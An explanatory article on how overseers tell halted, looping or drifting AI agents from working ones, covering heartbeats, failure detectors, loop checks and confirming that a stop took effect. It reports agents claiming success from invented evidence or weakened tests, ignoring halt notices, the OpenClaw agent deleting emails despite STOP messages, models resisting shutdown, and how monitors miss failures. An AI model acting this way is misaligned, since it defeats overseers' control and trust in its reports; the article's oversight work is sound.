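# How human overseers detect when an AI agent has stopped, paused or changed behaviour

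## What does it mean for an AI agent to stop, pause or change its behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. People use agents to repair software, search the web and handle files, often for long stretches and often without watching. The overseer is the person who has to notice when the work has halted, when the agent needs an answer, or when it has begun to act differently. The overseer may be the user who gave the instruction, an engineer on call for a service that contains the agent, or a member of the monitoring staff at the model's developer.

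A user who ran one agent in one window could keep track of it by reading along. Many users now run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, which introduces a status screen for the company's coding agent, says users previously worked with several terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next.

### One run, step by step

A harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the agent loop, executes tools, sets permissions and shows status. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes what a harness does when a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts.

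1. The harness sends the model the instruction, together with the conversation so far and a list of the available tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call, a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, three tests fail, and the harness adds the output to the conversation.
3. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of its test file, and the harness supplies them.
4. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second test run. All three tests pass.
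5. The model responds with text only, reporting that it has fixed the bug. Because this response contains no tool call, the loop ends, and the harness issues a closing record with the final text, the cost and an identifier for the session.

The trace is the time-ordered record of these messages, tool calls and results. The model computes only when the harness queries it, so "the agent has stopped" always describes the run. It means that the harness is no longer sending queries, or that a query or tool call has not returned.

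A run ends normally when a response arrives without a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same rule in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that the last message is often an answer to the user's request but may also be a question to the user. The loop ends and control returns to the user in both cases, so a finished job and one that needs an answer can be told apart only by the wording of the message.

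The closing record in Anthropic's harness labels how the run ended, either as "success" or as one of several errors, including reaching the turn limit, reaching the spending limit and a fault during execution. A separate field, the stop reason, gives a machine-readable reason why the model's last response ended, which can be a normal end, too much output or a refusal. This field is empty after a crash. Neither field is evidence that the repair was sound. If the model had made the tests pass by weakening them, the record would still read "success". This would be a silent failure, which produces no error message, alert or other outward sign.

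### The states of a run

An agent's run is always in one of roughly eight states, several of which look alike to someone who sees only a screen.

| State | What is happening | What it can look like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The model is generating a response | Waiting for a tool, or repeating itself |
| Waiting for a tool | A command, such as a long test run, has not returned | Working, or crashed if nothing on the screen moves |
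| Waiting for approval | The harness holds a tool call until the user allows it | Working or crashed, if the question is out of view |
| Held by a usage limit | The provider accepts no more requests for a time | Waiting for a tool, or crashed |
| Repeating itself | The loop runs, but the same calls recur without progress | Working |
| Finished | The last response contained no tool call | Waiting for an answer |
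| Crashed | The process has ended or no longer responds | Waiting for a tool, or stopped by a person |
| Stopped by a person | Somebody cancelled the run | Crashed |

Status displays group these states into broader categories. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen with six states: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed and stopped. "Working" covers both generating a response and running tools. Neither repetition nor reaching a usage limit has its own state, so an agent running the same failing test for the thirtieth time still counts as working, and its icon keeps moving. "Stopped" covers a session that the user ended, a process that something outside Claude Code ended, and a session that ended while the background service was off.

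The shape of the icon carries a second piece of information, whether the underlying process is alive. This helps, though a live process is not proof of progress: a session that was in the middle of a response when the computer went to sleep can come back unresponsive. (Engineers often check for life with a heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals to show that a process is still running.)

The same difficulty arises for programs that monitor agents. Google Cloud separates terminal task states, such as completed, failed and cancelled, from an interrupted state, in which the task needs more information and can still be resumed. Corti, a healthcare AI company, offers two interfaces to its agents. One of them reports a task as "failed" when it only needs someone to log in, and explains this in the accompanying text. A monitoring program that checks only the state will treat the task as over,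 even though a person could have resumed it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, likewise uses the stop reason "cancelled" for a pressed Stop button, a time-out and a lost connection, according to its *Agent Loop* documentation.

Tools also differ in the colours they use for each status. Yellow means that the session needs input in Claude Code's agent view, but it means busy in CACD's *Status Detection*, which describes a tool that infers the status of several coding agents from their screen output.

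### Four kinds of change

A run can also continue with a change in the agent's permissions, the model doing the work, or the quality or goal of the work.

Permissions are the easiest to check. A mode is a setting that changes what an agent may do or how it works, and Anthropic's harness has six permission modes. In one, the agent explores and proposes without editing the user's source files. In another it edits files without asking, and in a third it runs almost everything without asking. The user usually makes the switch and so knows about it, but according to Anthropic, a session started from the agent view begins in a mode that depends on how the user opened that screen. Bolin explains that when the approval mode changes partway through a Codex run, the harness adds a message with the new permissions to the conversation. This message informs the model, but an overseer learns of the change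 only by looking at the setting or the trace.

An overseer who does not check which mode an agent is in can make a mode error. Behind Human Error's *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines this as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the device is in another. For example, a user who believes that an agent will only propose changes might type "tidy up the configuration files" and find that the agent has rewritten them. The same chapter treats the error as a joint breakdown between a person who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, describe this as a drawback of flexibility, because each added mode gives the supervisor one more thing to track.

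An overseer can also see a change of model, at least where the harness displays the model's name, as the header of the agent view does. An overseer who misses the name can detect the change only from the agent's work. The model can change without the overseer choosing a new one. If a developer names no model, Anthropic's harness picks a default based on the login method and the subscription, so the same program can run on different models under two accounts. The model can also change through fallback, in which a request is automatically handed to a different, usually less capable, model.

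The trace has no field for quality. The harness records cost, turns and errors, and all three can be ordinary in a run of poor work. An overseer can therefore detect drift, a change over time in how an agent behaves on the same kind of task, only by comparing many runs. Drift can also have causes outside the overseer's own settings. For example, Anthropic's harness has an "effort" option that controls how much reasoning the model applies, and if the developer leaves it unset, the harness uses the model's default.

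A change of goal or scope is only partly visible. Suppose an agent that set out to repair auth.ts starts to rewrite neighbouring files. Every edit is in the trace, but no message marks the point at which the task grew. One cause is compaction. When a conversation approaches the maximum length that the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. The harness issues a notice that compaction has occurred, but the notice does not list what was lost. If the user had said at the start to leave the test file alone, the first sign that this instruction was lost may be an edit to that file.

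The user may see no sign of a change before any such edit. Bolin shows that in Codex the model's reasoning reaches the user's machine as a summary and an encrypted block, so the user cannot see a change in the agent's goal that appears in neither the summary nor an action.

Research on airline cockpits uses the term "automation surprise" for when operators discover that an automated system has done something they did not expect, or has not done something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time left to recover. They found the risk greatest where the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, where users have gaps in their understanding of it, and where it gives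 weak feedback about its present and future activity. Long agent runs meet the first condition by design. Whether they meet the other two depends on the user's knowledge and on the interface.

### Who is watching

The user knows best what the task was meant to be and is therefore the natural judge of scope, but often sees only a summary of the agent's work. In the agent view of Anthropic's harness, each session gets one line of text. While the agent works, the harness refreshes that line from the session's own output at most once every 15 seconds. A small model also writes a new summary at the end of each turn and every few minutes during a long one. Subagents, the helpers that a session can start for parts of a job, have no rows of their own. The user can open the full transcript, but the screen is meant to make that unnecessary most of the time.

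An on-call engineer for a service that runs agents for many users sees whatever the team chose to save. The harness supplies closing labels, stop reasons, costs and turn counts. It also offers hooks, which are pieces of the team's own code that run at set points, such as after each tool call, and can keep an audit record. With this data, the engineer would notice a jump in turn-limit errors across a thousand runs, which would be hard for any single user to see. The engineer would miss one agent that had strayed from its instructions unless the team stores conversations and somebody reads them.

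Monitoring staff at the model's developer can potentially compare requests from many customers. They may also have access to material that the user lacks. For example, OpenAI's servers can decrypt the reasoning that Codex users receive in encrypted form, according to Bolin. For customers who have opted out of data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so there is nothing to decrypt later. The developer's staff know about the user's computer only from the tool results in the conversation, and about the user's intentions only from what the user typed.

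Human overseers cannot read everything, so they rely partly on automated monitors. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes systems that track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and halt the run or pass it to a person. It warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators or miss critical failures.

### Measuring whether people notice

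Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, covers both kinds of error an overseer can make. Reporting a change that happened is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a change when nothing relevant has changed is a false alarm, and staying silent in that case is a correct rejection.

Suppose an engineer reviews 200 runs. In 100 of them the permission mode changed partway, and in the other 100 it did not. She flags 80 of the changed runs and 10 of the unchanged ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate 10%. The standard measure of how well she tells the two apart is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, gives the usual formula:

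d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 80% it is 0.84 and for 10% it is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A person who guesses has a d′ of zero. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used two alarm systems, one with a d′ of 2.6 and one with 1.05. With half of the inspected products faulty, 90% of the better system's alarms were correct, compared with 70% of the weaker system's.

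The hit rate alone would be misleading, because a second engineer who also catches 80% of the changes but flags 40% of the unchanged runs has a d′ of only 1.1. A third engineer with the same sensitivity as the first might score 60% hits and 3% false alarms by setting a stricter criterion, which is the level of evidence needed to report a change. People can adjust their criterion to suit the consequences of each kind of error, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains.

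Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that much research on sustained attention has blurred this distinction. When people watch for rare events, their hit rate falls over time. This may be because they see less well or because they have become more reluctant to respond. If they raise almost no false alarms to begin with, researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from the data.

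An alarm is also less likely to be correct when changes are rare. If only 10 runs in 1,000 contain a change, the first engineer's hit and false-alarm rates would give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be correct.

Sensitivity does not measure how quickly people detect a change. An engineer who recognises a wrong mode after four minutes and one who takes four hours both score a hit. Detection delay is the time between a change and the moment a responsible person recognises it. It is simple to calculate for a mode switch if the trace records when the switch happened. Drift seldom has a clear starting point, so its detection delay depends on when the investigator decides it began.

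## How can an overseer tell a halted agent from a busy one?

An agent that has produced no output for ten minutes may be running a long test suite, or it may have crashed in the second minute. *The Failure Mode Nobody Watches*, an article from the monitoring vendor AgentStatus, describes two faults that look just like work. In one, a worker process marks its job as "executing" and then dies, so the status never changes. In the other, the model provider sends the start of a response, then stops without closing the connection. Neither fault produces an error message, so an alert that counts errors does not fire.

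Broken runs are common, at least in research. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) needed 5,040 runs of coding agents for the complete data set in *Failure as a Process*. Of these, 1,197 ended abnormally or never completed, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure and the harness.

Computer scientists know the underlying problem from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and communicate only by messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered a system with no limit on how slowly a process may run or how long a message may take. In such a system, no process can tell whether another has died or is only very slow. To see why, suppose an observer gives up after an hour. A live process might need 61 minutes to reply, and until then the observer has received exactly what a dead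 process would have sent, which is nothing. A longer wait only moves the problem. (This follows from the assumptions of the model. The paper's theorem is about consensus: no procedure can guarantee that the processes will agree on a value if even one of them may die unannounced.)

Real machines usually reply within a predictable time, so an observer can set a timeout, a limit on waiting after which it treats the process as dead. The timeout guarantees a decision, but the observer will sometimes mistake a slow process for a dead one. Chandra and Toueg (1996) built a theory around such mistakes in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. Their failure detector keeps a list of suspected processes and can remove one when a late message arrives. They judge it by completeness, meaning it eventually suspects every crashed process, and by accuracy, which limits how often it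 suspects live ones. Completeness alone is not enough, because a detector could achieve it by suspecting every process.

A wrong suspicion should also do little harm. If an overseer mistakes a slow agent for a dead one and starts a replacement, two agents may end up editing the same files. Chandra and Toueg mention a system called Isis that forces a wrongly suspected process to crash, which makes the suspicion true. An overseer can do the equivalent by ending the old run before starting a new one, provided the stop command works.

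### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat monitor for an agent could work as follows.

1. The harness sends a short "still running" message to a separate monitoring program every 30 seconds.
2. The monitor records the arrival and waits for the next message.
3. If a message does not arrive on time, the monitor counts one miss. The next arrival sets the count back to zero.
4. After three misses in a row, the monitor alerts the overseer.

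An overseer who waits for the third missed beat detects a halt 60 to 90 seconds after it happens. The delay is 60 seconds if the agent halts just before a beat is due, and 90 seconds if it halts just after sending one.

Now suppose that the network loses 1% of beats, each independently of the others. Three losses in a row have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. An agent sends 2,880 beats a day, which gives about 0.003 false alarms per agent per day. A team with 1,000 agents would get about three a day. The number of misses that the monitor tolerates makes a large difference:

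| Misses before the alarm | Detection delay | False alarms per agent per day | False alarms per day, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 30 seconds | 29 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 30 to 60 seconds | 0.3 | 290 |
| 3 | 60 to 90 seconds | 0.003 | 3 |
| 4 | 90 to 120 seconds | 0.00003 | 0.03 |

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that heartbeats are lost independently. For *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004) sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan about ten times a second for a week. The network lost about 0.4% of nearly 6 million messages. If the losses were independent, the expected number of runs of three or more consecutive losses would be less than one for the whole week. The researchers recorded 48 runs of more than 25, and the longest lasted about two minutes. An outage of that length would block three or four heartbeats sent at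 30-second intervals, and the monitor would report every agent behind that connection as halted while all of them were still running.

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program must keep restarting to show that it is working properly. An agent's harness might start a ten-minute countdown at the beginning of each step and restart it whenever a step finishes. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog alerts the overseer or ends the run. The watchdog has to run outside the agent's process, because otherwise a crash would stop them both.

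AgentStatus recommends a simpler version for services that run many jobs. Every 30 seconds, a program looks for jobs that have been queued or executing for longer than a set limit, such as five minutes, and marks them as failed. It changes the status only if the job is still listed as queued or executing, so a job that has just finished keeps its result. A limit on the whole job suits short tasks, but a limit on each step is more useful for an agent whose work can take hours.

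### Timeouts that adapt

A fixed timeout is too short for a slow network and needlessly long for a fast one. Chandra and Toueg outline a remedy in which the monitor lengthens its timeout for a process each time it finds that it wrongly suspected that process of crashing. The phi accrual detector of Hayashibara and colleagues replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a level of suspicion that rises the longer the process stays silent.

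The detector stores the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the tests, and calculates the mean and spread of the gaps. It then fits a normal curve to the gaps and uses it to estimate how likely a live process would be to stay silent for this long:

φ = −log₁₀(probability that the next beat comes even later than now)

If the monitor raises an alarm at φ = 1, it should be wrong about 10% of the time. At φ = 2 it should be wrong about 1% of the time, and at φ = 3 about 0.1%. For example, if beats arrive every 30 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, φ reaches 3 after about 36 seconds of silence. With a standard deviation of 10 seconds, it takes about 61 seconds, so the monitor waits longer when beats are less regular, without anyone changing a setting.

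These percentages hold only if the normal curve fits. By the formula, an alarm at φ = 8 should be wrong once in 100 million times. In the test between Switzerland and Japan, the rate of false suspicions dropped sharply as the threshold rose from 8 to 12, because single lost messages stopped triggering suspicion, but thresholds above 10 or 11 made detection much slower. The curve describes small variations in timing well but lost messages badly, so engineers should treat φ as an adjustable scale rather than a literal probability.

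Engineers use both kinds of timeout. In the documentation for Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* gives a default threshold of 8 with a heartbeat every second, and suggests that 12 may suit cloud services. Users can also add a fixed margin for temporary pauses. A slide in the University of Illinois lecture *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra* gives a detection time of 10 to 15 seconds for the Cassandra database when φ = 5. Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration* also describes a phi detector, but the default is a fixed deadline, which the documentation's example sets at 120 seconds of silence with heartbeats every 5 seconds.

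Measuring suspicion by degree also lets a system respond in stages. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a program that first stops sending new jobs to a suspected worker, then gives its unfinished jobs to others, and removes the worker only when suspicion is high. A harness could likewise grey out an agent's icon when suspicion is low and send an alert only when it is higher.

### Signs of progress

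A heartbeat shows only that some part of the harness is running. If a background thread sends the heartbeats, they will continue even while the agent loop waits on a dead connection or the agent works on something useless. To learn whether the work is advancing, the overseer needs a signal that comes from the work itself.

| Signal | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used (the units of text that a model reads and writes) | The model is receiving and answering requests | A repeating agent uses tokens at the normal rate |
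| Completed steps | Tools are returning results | The results may be the same error each time |
| New or changed files | The agent is producing something | The files may be wrong or in the wrong place |
| Newly passed tests | Part of the task meets a check | The agent may have weakened the test |
| Changed state of the target system | An action had an effect | The effect may not be the one the user wanted |

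Zhao and colleagues give an example in which several of these signals would have misled an overseer. A GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At its second step, the command to enter the repository failed without any output, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory. A count of completed steps or new files would have shown steady progress until step 23, when a command returned the error "not a git repository".

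The same delay appeared across the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated. The runs came from seven 2025 models in three harnesses, and the median run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

A time limit on each step is the simplest progress check, but the length of healthy steps varies far more than the interval between heartbeats. If an agent takes 200 steps a day and 1% of its healthy steps take longer than ten minutes, a ten-minute limit will produce two false alarms a day. With 1,000 agents, it would produce 2,000 a day, compared with three from the heartbeat monitor. Few teams could investigate 2,000 alarms a day.

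Raising the limit for every step would slow the detection of real halts. It is better to set a separate limit for each kind of step, which the harness can apply because it calls each tool itself. Reading a file should take seconds, while a full test suite may take half an hour. AgentStatus recommends measuring the time since the last token arrived while the model is responding, because an open connection that delivers nothing is one of the hardest faults to spot.

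### Detecting loops

An agent stuck in a loop passes every liveness and speed check because it still sends heartbeats, finishes its steps on time and uses tokens while repeating the same actions.

The simplest loop detector compares tool calls. The harness stores the name, arguments and result of each recent call, and if the same combination comes up, say, five times in a row, it pauses the run or alerts the overseer. This rule will flag an agent that sensibly checks every minute whether a long build has finished, and miss one that keeps repeating a search with one word changed. AgentStatus describes a travel agent that queried a flight service 18 times in one turn after the first search had found nothing. The article names no team for this or its other examples, so they are hard to verify. A rule against identical calls would miss such a run if the inputs varied, but a cap on calls per turn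 would stop it.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, use a more careful definition. They count a step as repetition if the agent returns to the same sub-goal with the same tool and target, its actions amount to the same thing, and nothing material has changed in the meantime. Running the tests again after an edit is therefore not repetition. In one case from *Terminal-World* (2026), a terminal was waiting for the end of a block of text and stayed stuck while the agent tried over successive steps to get out. This definition would catch that case, but a plain comparison of commands might not. Applying the definition takes judgement, so Suvarna and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to label the runs.

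Published counts suggest that loops and badly timed endings are a large share of agent failures. MAST, a 2025 failure taxonomy, drew on 1,600 traces from multi-agent systems. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that step repetition made up 15.7% of the failures, not recognising when to stop 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. Suvarna and colleagues applied a similar taxonomy to single agents in October 2026. Repetition was among the most frequent failures for all three models they tested, though the two small models repeated themselves more than the large one, GLM-5.2. *Sentry* (2026) adds the planning stall, in which the agent recognises its objective but never turns it into a concrete next step.

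However, many unproductive runs never repeat a command. Zhao and colleagues looked at what agents did after the point from which no failed run recovered. Only 18% gave up promptly, and 15% mainly repeated the same approach, which a loop detector might notice. Another 24% kept trying plausible fixes for the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could detect a lost run while it was still going. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the beginning of a run and had to judge whether it had already passed the point of no recovery. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task's name. When given the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%. The improvement was largest, from 3% to 22%, in runs where the agent had ignored a requirement. An overseer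 who knows what the user asked for therefore has an advantage over a monitor given only the agent's activity.

Because detection is this weak, teams also set hard limits on steps, time and spending. AgentStatus describes a research agent that split a question into 14 parts, split each part into 14, then split each of those into 14 again, resulting in 2,744 model calls. The user gave up after 90 seconds, but the agent ran for 31 minutes until it reached a daily cost cap. A spending limit is crude, but it works even when nobody understands what the agent is doing. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents that includes such runaway loops and endless retries. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* advises companies to track what their agents consume for this reason. At the lowest level of its maturity scale, companies leave failures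 to "whoever notices first".

### Stop reasons and notices

When a run ends, the harness can often record why. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, identifies time-outs, step limits and overfull context (more text than the model can take in) mainly from explicit signals in the software, but it has to read the trace to find reasoning errors.

The stop reason of the model's last response narrows the possibilities further, although a normal end can mean either that the agent finished the job or that it asked a question. An output limit means that the response broke off, so the last sentence or file may be incomplete. A refusal may end the run or trigger a fallback. If the connection stalls, there is no stop reason because the response never ended. A healthy response in progress has no stop reason either, so the overseer can tell the two apart only with a time limit.

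A service with many agents can look for jobs that never finished by comparing the jobs it submitted with those that reached a final state. AgentStatus gives the example of a team whose provider accepted every request but dropped about 2% of them when it was busy. The provider reported no errors, and the team found the gap only by comparing its two logs. This method counts a job as failed if it has no recorded ending by its deadline, whatever the cause.

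"Done" and "needs input" notices spare the user from watching the screen. When no notice arrives, the agent may still be working, the harness may have crashed before it could send one, or the notice may have gone to a closed laptop. A user who relies on notices alone will assume in all three cases that the agent is still working, and an agent that needs a one-word answer can sit idle overnight. A heartbeat alongside the notices would reveal a crash. A reminder that repeats until someone answers would help with missed questions, though too many reminders can also cause problems.

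In *AI Agent Silent Failures*, a self-published and unverified anecdote written in the voice of the agent, Renze describes a health check that looked every two minutes to see whether a chat service was running. The service stopped, and over the next six hours the check ran 180 times and logged the same warning each time. The script had no instruction to alert a person, so nobody knew the service was down until slow replies prompted an investigation. Renze then added an alert and stopped the service on purpose to test it. The alert failed because of a bug in the notification code, which had never run before.

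A reader commenting on the article points out that some agents are idle for good reasons, such as waiting for a trigger or the next batch of work, so an alarm at every silence would be wrong for them. The commenter suggests that an agent should say why it is inactive and when it expects to resume. The monitor could then raise an alarm if the agent has not resumed by then.

### When the agent reports completion too early

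A "done" notice shows only that the run has ended, and the task may still be incomplete. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two stopping errors. An agent stops too late if it keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. It stops too early if its last output does not meet the end conditions in its instructions. A late stop is fairly easy to find by looking for activity after the final answer. To find an early stop, someone has to know the end conditions and check the output against them.

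An agent that stops early can appear to have finished its task. In one run in *Terminal-World*, an agent had to fix a document's layout by replacing words with synonyms from a supplied list. It put in arbitrary shorter words, saw that the layout warnings had gone, and marked the task as complete. It had checked the layout but not whether its replacements were on the list. *AgentAbstain* (2026) records a cruder case, in which Gemini 3 Flash invented an entire response without calling any tools. An overseer can catch this kind easily, because a report of completed actions cannot be true if the trace contains no tool calls.

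In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the run did not recover. A claim of success late in a long and troubled run therefore deserves particular suspicion.

Many agents also finish without a visible final check. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, used an automatic rule to look for verification near the end of each run, and found it in 23.8% to 36.6% of runs on three benchmarks and 66.2% on a fourth. Some agents may have checked their work earlier, so these figures do not measure how many reports were false. They do show that an overseer cannot assume an agent tested its work before reporting that it was done.

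The most direct remedy is for the harness or the overseer to run a check that the agent cannot edit, such as a separate copy of the tests. Where no such check exists, a second model can review the trace. Suvarna and colleagues measured how well this works by asking reviewer models to choose a successful attempt from 32 at each task. They told the reviewers to ignore the agent's claims and judge only the commands and outputs. On the easier of two benchmarks, a random pick succeeded 42.0% of the time and a perfect reviewer would have reached 85.0%. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2%.

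On one task, the small model rated 31 of its own 32 attempts as successful when only one was. An overseer who relied on that review would have accepted nearly every failed attempt. GLM-5.2, a stronger reviewer, picked the successful attempt from the same 32, but it also only read the logs. Suvarna and colleagues propose that future reviewers write and run their own tests on the finished work.

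## How can an overseer confirm that a stop or pause took effect?

When a user presses Stop, the screen usually changes at once. This shows that the harness received the request, but work already under way may continue. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test on Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. A keyboard interrupt during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change. The program then exited with code 0, which normally means success.

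For example, a user might run an agent that updates the prices in an online shop. One sub-agent collects prices from suppliers and another edits the catalogue. The main agent has also set up a job that publishes the edits every hour. The user presses Stop at 14:10.

### From the Stop button to the last live process

A Stop button sends a command to the harness, which can act on it without the model, while a typed "stop" goes to the model as text. Joshi explains that a harness can insert such a message at the agent's next step or queue it until the current work ends. If the harness queues it, the agent may finish the job before the model receives it.

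Once the harness receives the command, it must stop issuing work. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, the harness checks an interrupt flag while it executes tool calls, so a stop takes effect only at the next check. Joshi warns that a tool call can still run if the harness checks only once per step. Checking before every tool call and every model request prevents this. The harness must also withdraw any open approval request, because a late click on "Allow" can still run the step.

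The model may be halfway through a response when the stop arrives. The provider's servers might generate text for a little longer, but that text has no effect if the harness discards it. But some harnesses start read-only tool calls before the response is complete, so a search or file read may already be running.

A tool call that has left the harness is harder to stop. The harness can end a command on the user's computer, along with every process that command started. But closing the connection may not cancel a request to another company's server, such as an order or a payment. The shop's server may save a price that the sub-agent sent one second before 14:10, even though nothing is waiting for the reply.

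Each sub-agent runs its own loop, so it stops with the main agent only if the harness passes the stop command to it. The agents may also have started background programs, such as a test server. Some harnesses leave these running on purpose, and a program that has detached may not appear on the harness's status screen.

The computer's scheduler starts the hourly publishing job whether or not the agent is running. At 15:00 the job would publish any half-finished edits in the catalogue. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and argues that a clean stop must close each of them.

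Ending a run also does not cancel the passwords and access keys that the agents used, so any surviving process with a copy can keep using them. Some systems accept a temporary key until it expires, even after someone has closed the account it belongs to.

### Why an acknowledgement is not enough

A stop request is a command or message to stop the agent. An acknowledgement is a reply from the harness or the model showing that the request arrived. Independent confirmation is evidence from outside the agent and its harness that the activity has ended.

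*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents acknowledge a halt and how often they obey it. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After the first or second command, a halt notice appeared in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Acknowledged it | Stopped |
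|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

After the notice, the two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They tended to finish the work and then mention that someone had asked them to stop. The experiment was small and used one short task and older models, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But it shows that an overseer cannot treat an agent's statement that it was asked to stop as proof that it stopped.

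*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, counts acknowledging a pause while still calling tools as an "interruption failure". In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) found that agents often acknowledged a restriction and then kept pursuing the forbidden goal.

A user's stop messages also failed in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent, to her email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to, but it started deleting emails. A screenshot reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continues to issue commands. In a post quoted by PC Gamer (2026), Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to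 run to her Mac mini, the computer that hosted the agent.

Yue said that her large inbox had triggered compaction and that the summary lost her instruction to wait. This explains the deletions but not why her later messages failed. A message queue could have delayed them, or a command already running could have kept deleting emails. Accounts of the damage differ. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

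A stop is more reliable when it does not depend on the model's cooperation. Munirathinam added a program to the harness that scanned every tool result for a halt notice and ended the loop when it found one. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped all 120 runs with a notice and none of the 60 without one. When the same models received the notice without the program, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn once the program finds the notice. The program would not have stopped anything running outside the loop.

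According to Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, the KILLBENCH benchmark by Sechan Lee, Hyounghun Kim and Sangdon Park tests whether external signals alone can halt a malicious web agent, without access to the model or the computer running it. It compares four stopping methods on models including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3, according to a summary by PulseAugur. Lee and Park had earlier proposed one such method, which puts text into a web page to trigger the agent's own safety training. The benchmark is most relevant to website owners facing someone else's agent, since an overseer who controls the harness and the access keys has stronger options.

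Some models have resisted being shut down in controlled tests reviewed by Perez, so a stop should rely on controls that the agent cannot alter.

The opposite problem occurs when an agent obeys the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. The stop mechanism therefore has to verify who is giving the command.

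### A checklist for one agent, two sub-agents and a scheduled job

The best evidence of a halt comes from the records of the systems the agent acts on, such as the shop's own record of catalogue changes. Missing heartbeats are weak evidence, since a network fault can also interrupt them. The overseer of the price-updating agent could proceed as follows.

1. Press Stop and write down the time, 14:10. If the screen now shows "stopped", this is only an acknowledgement.
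2. Disable the publishing job in the scheduler before its next run at 15:00, and check that no copy of it is running now.
3. Open the traces of the main agent and both sub-agents. Each should end with a recorded reason and contain no new tool call after the stop. End any run that is still open.
4. List the live processes on every computer that the agents used. End any that belong to them, then list the processes again.
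5. Revoke the keys for the supplier sites and the catalogue. Try a harmless read request with each old key and check that the server refuses it.
6. Read the catalogue's own change log from 14:10 onwards. Match each change to a call that was already on its way, and investigate any change that has no match.
7. Make a list of tool calls with unknown outcomes, and check at the receiving system whether each one took effect.
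8. Look at the change log again shortly after 15:00 to confirm that the job did not run.

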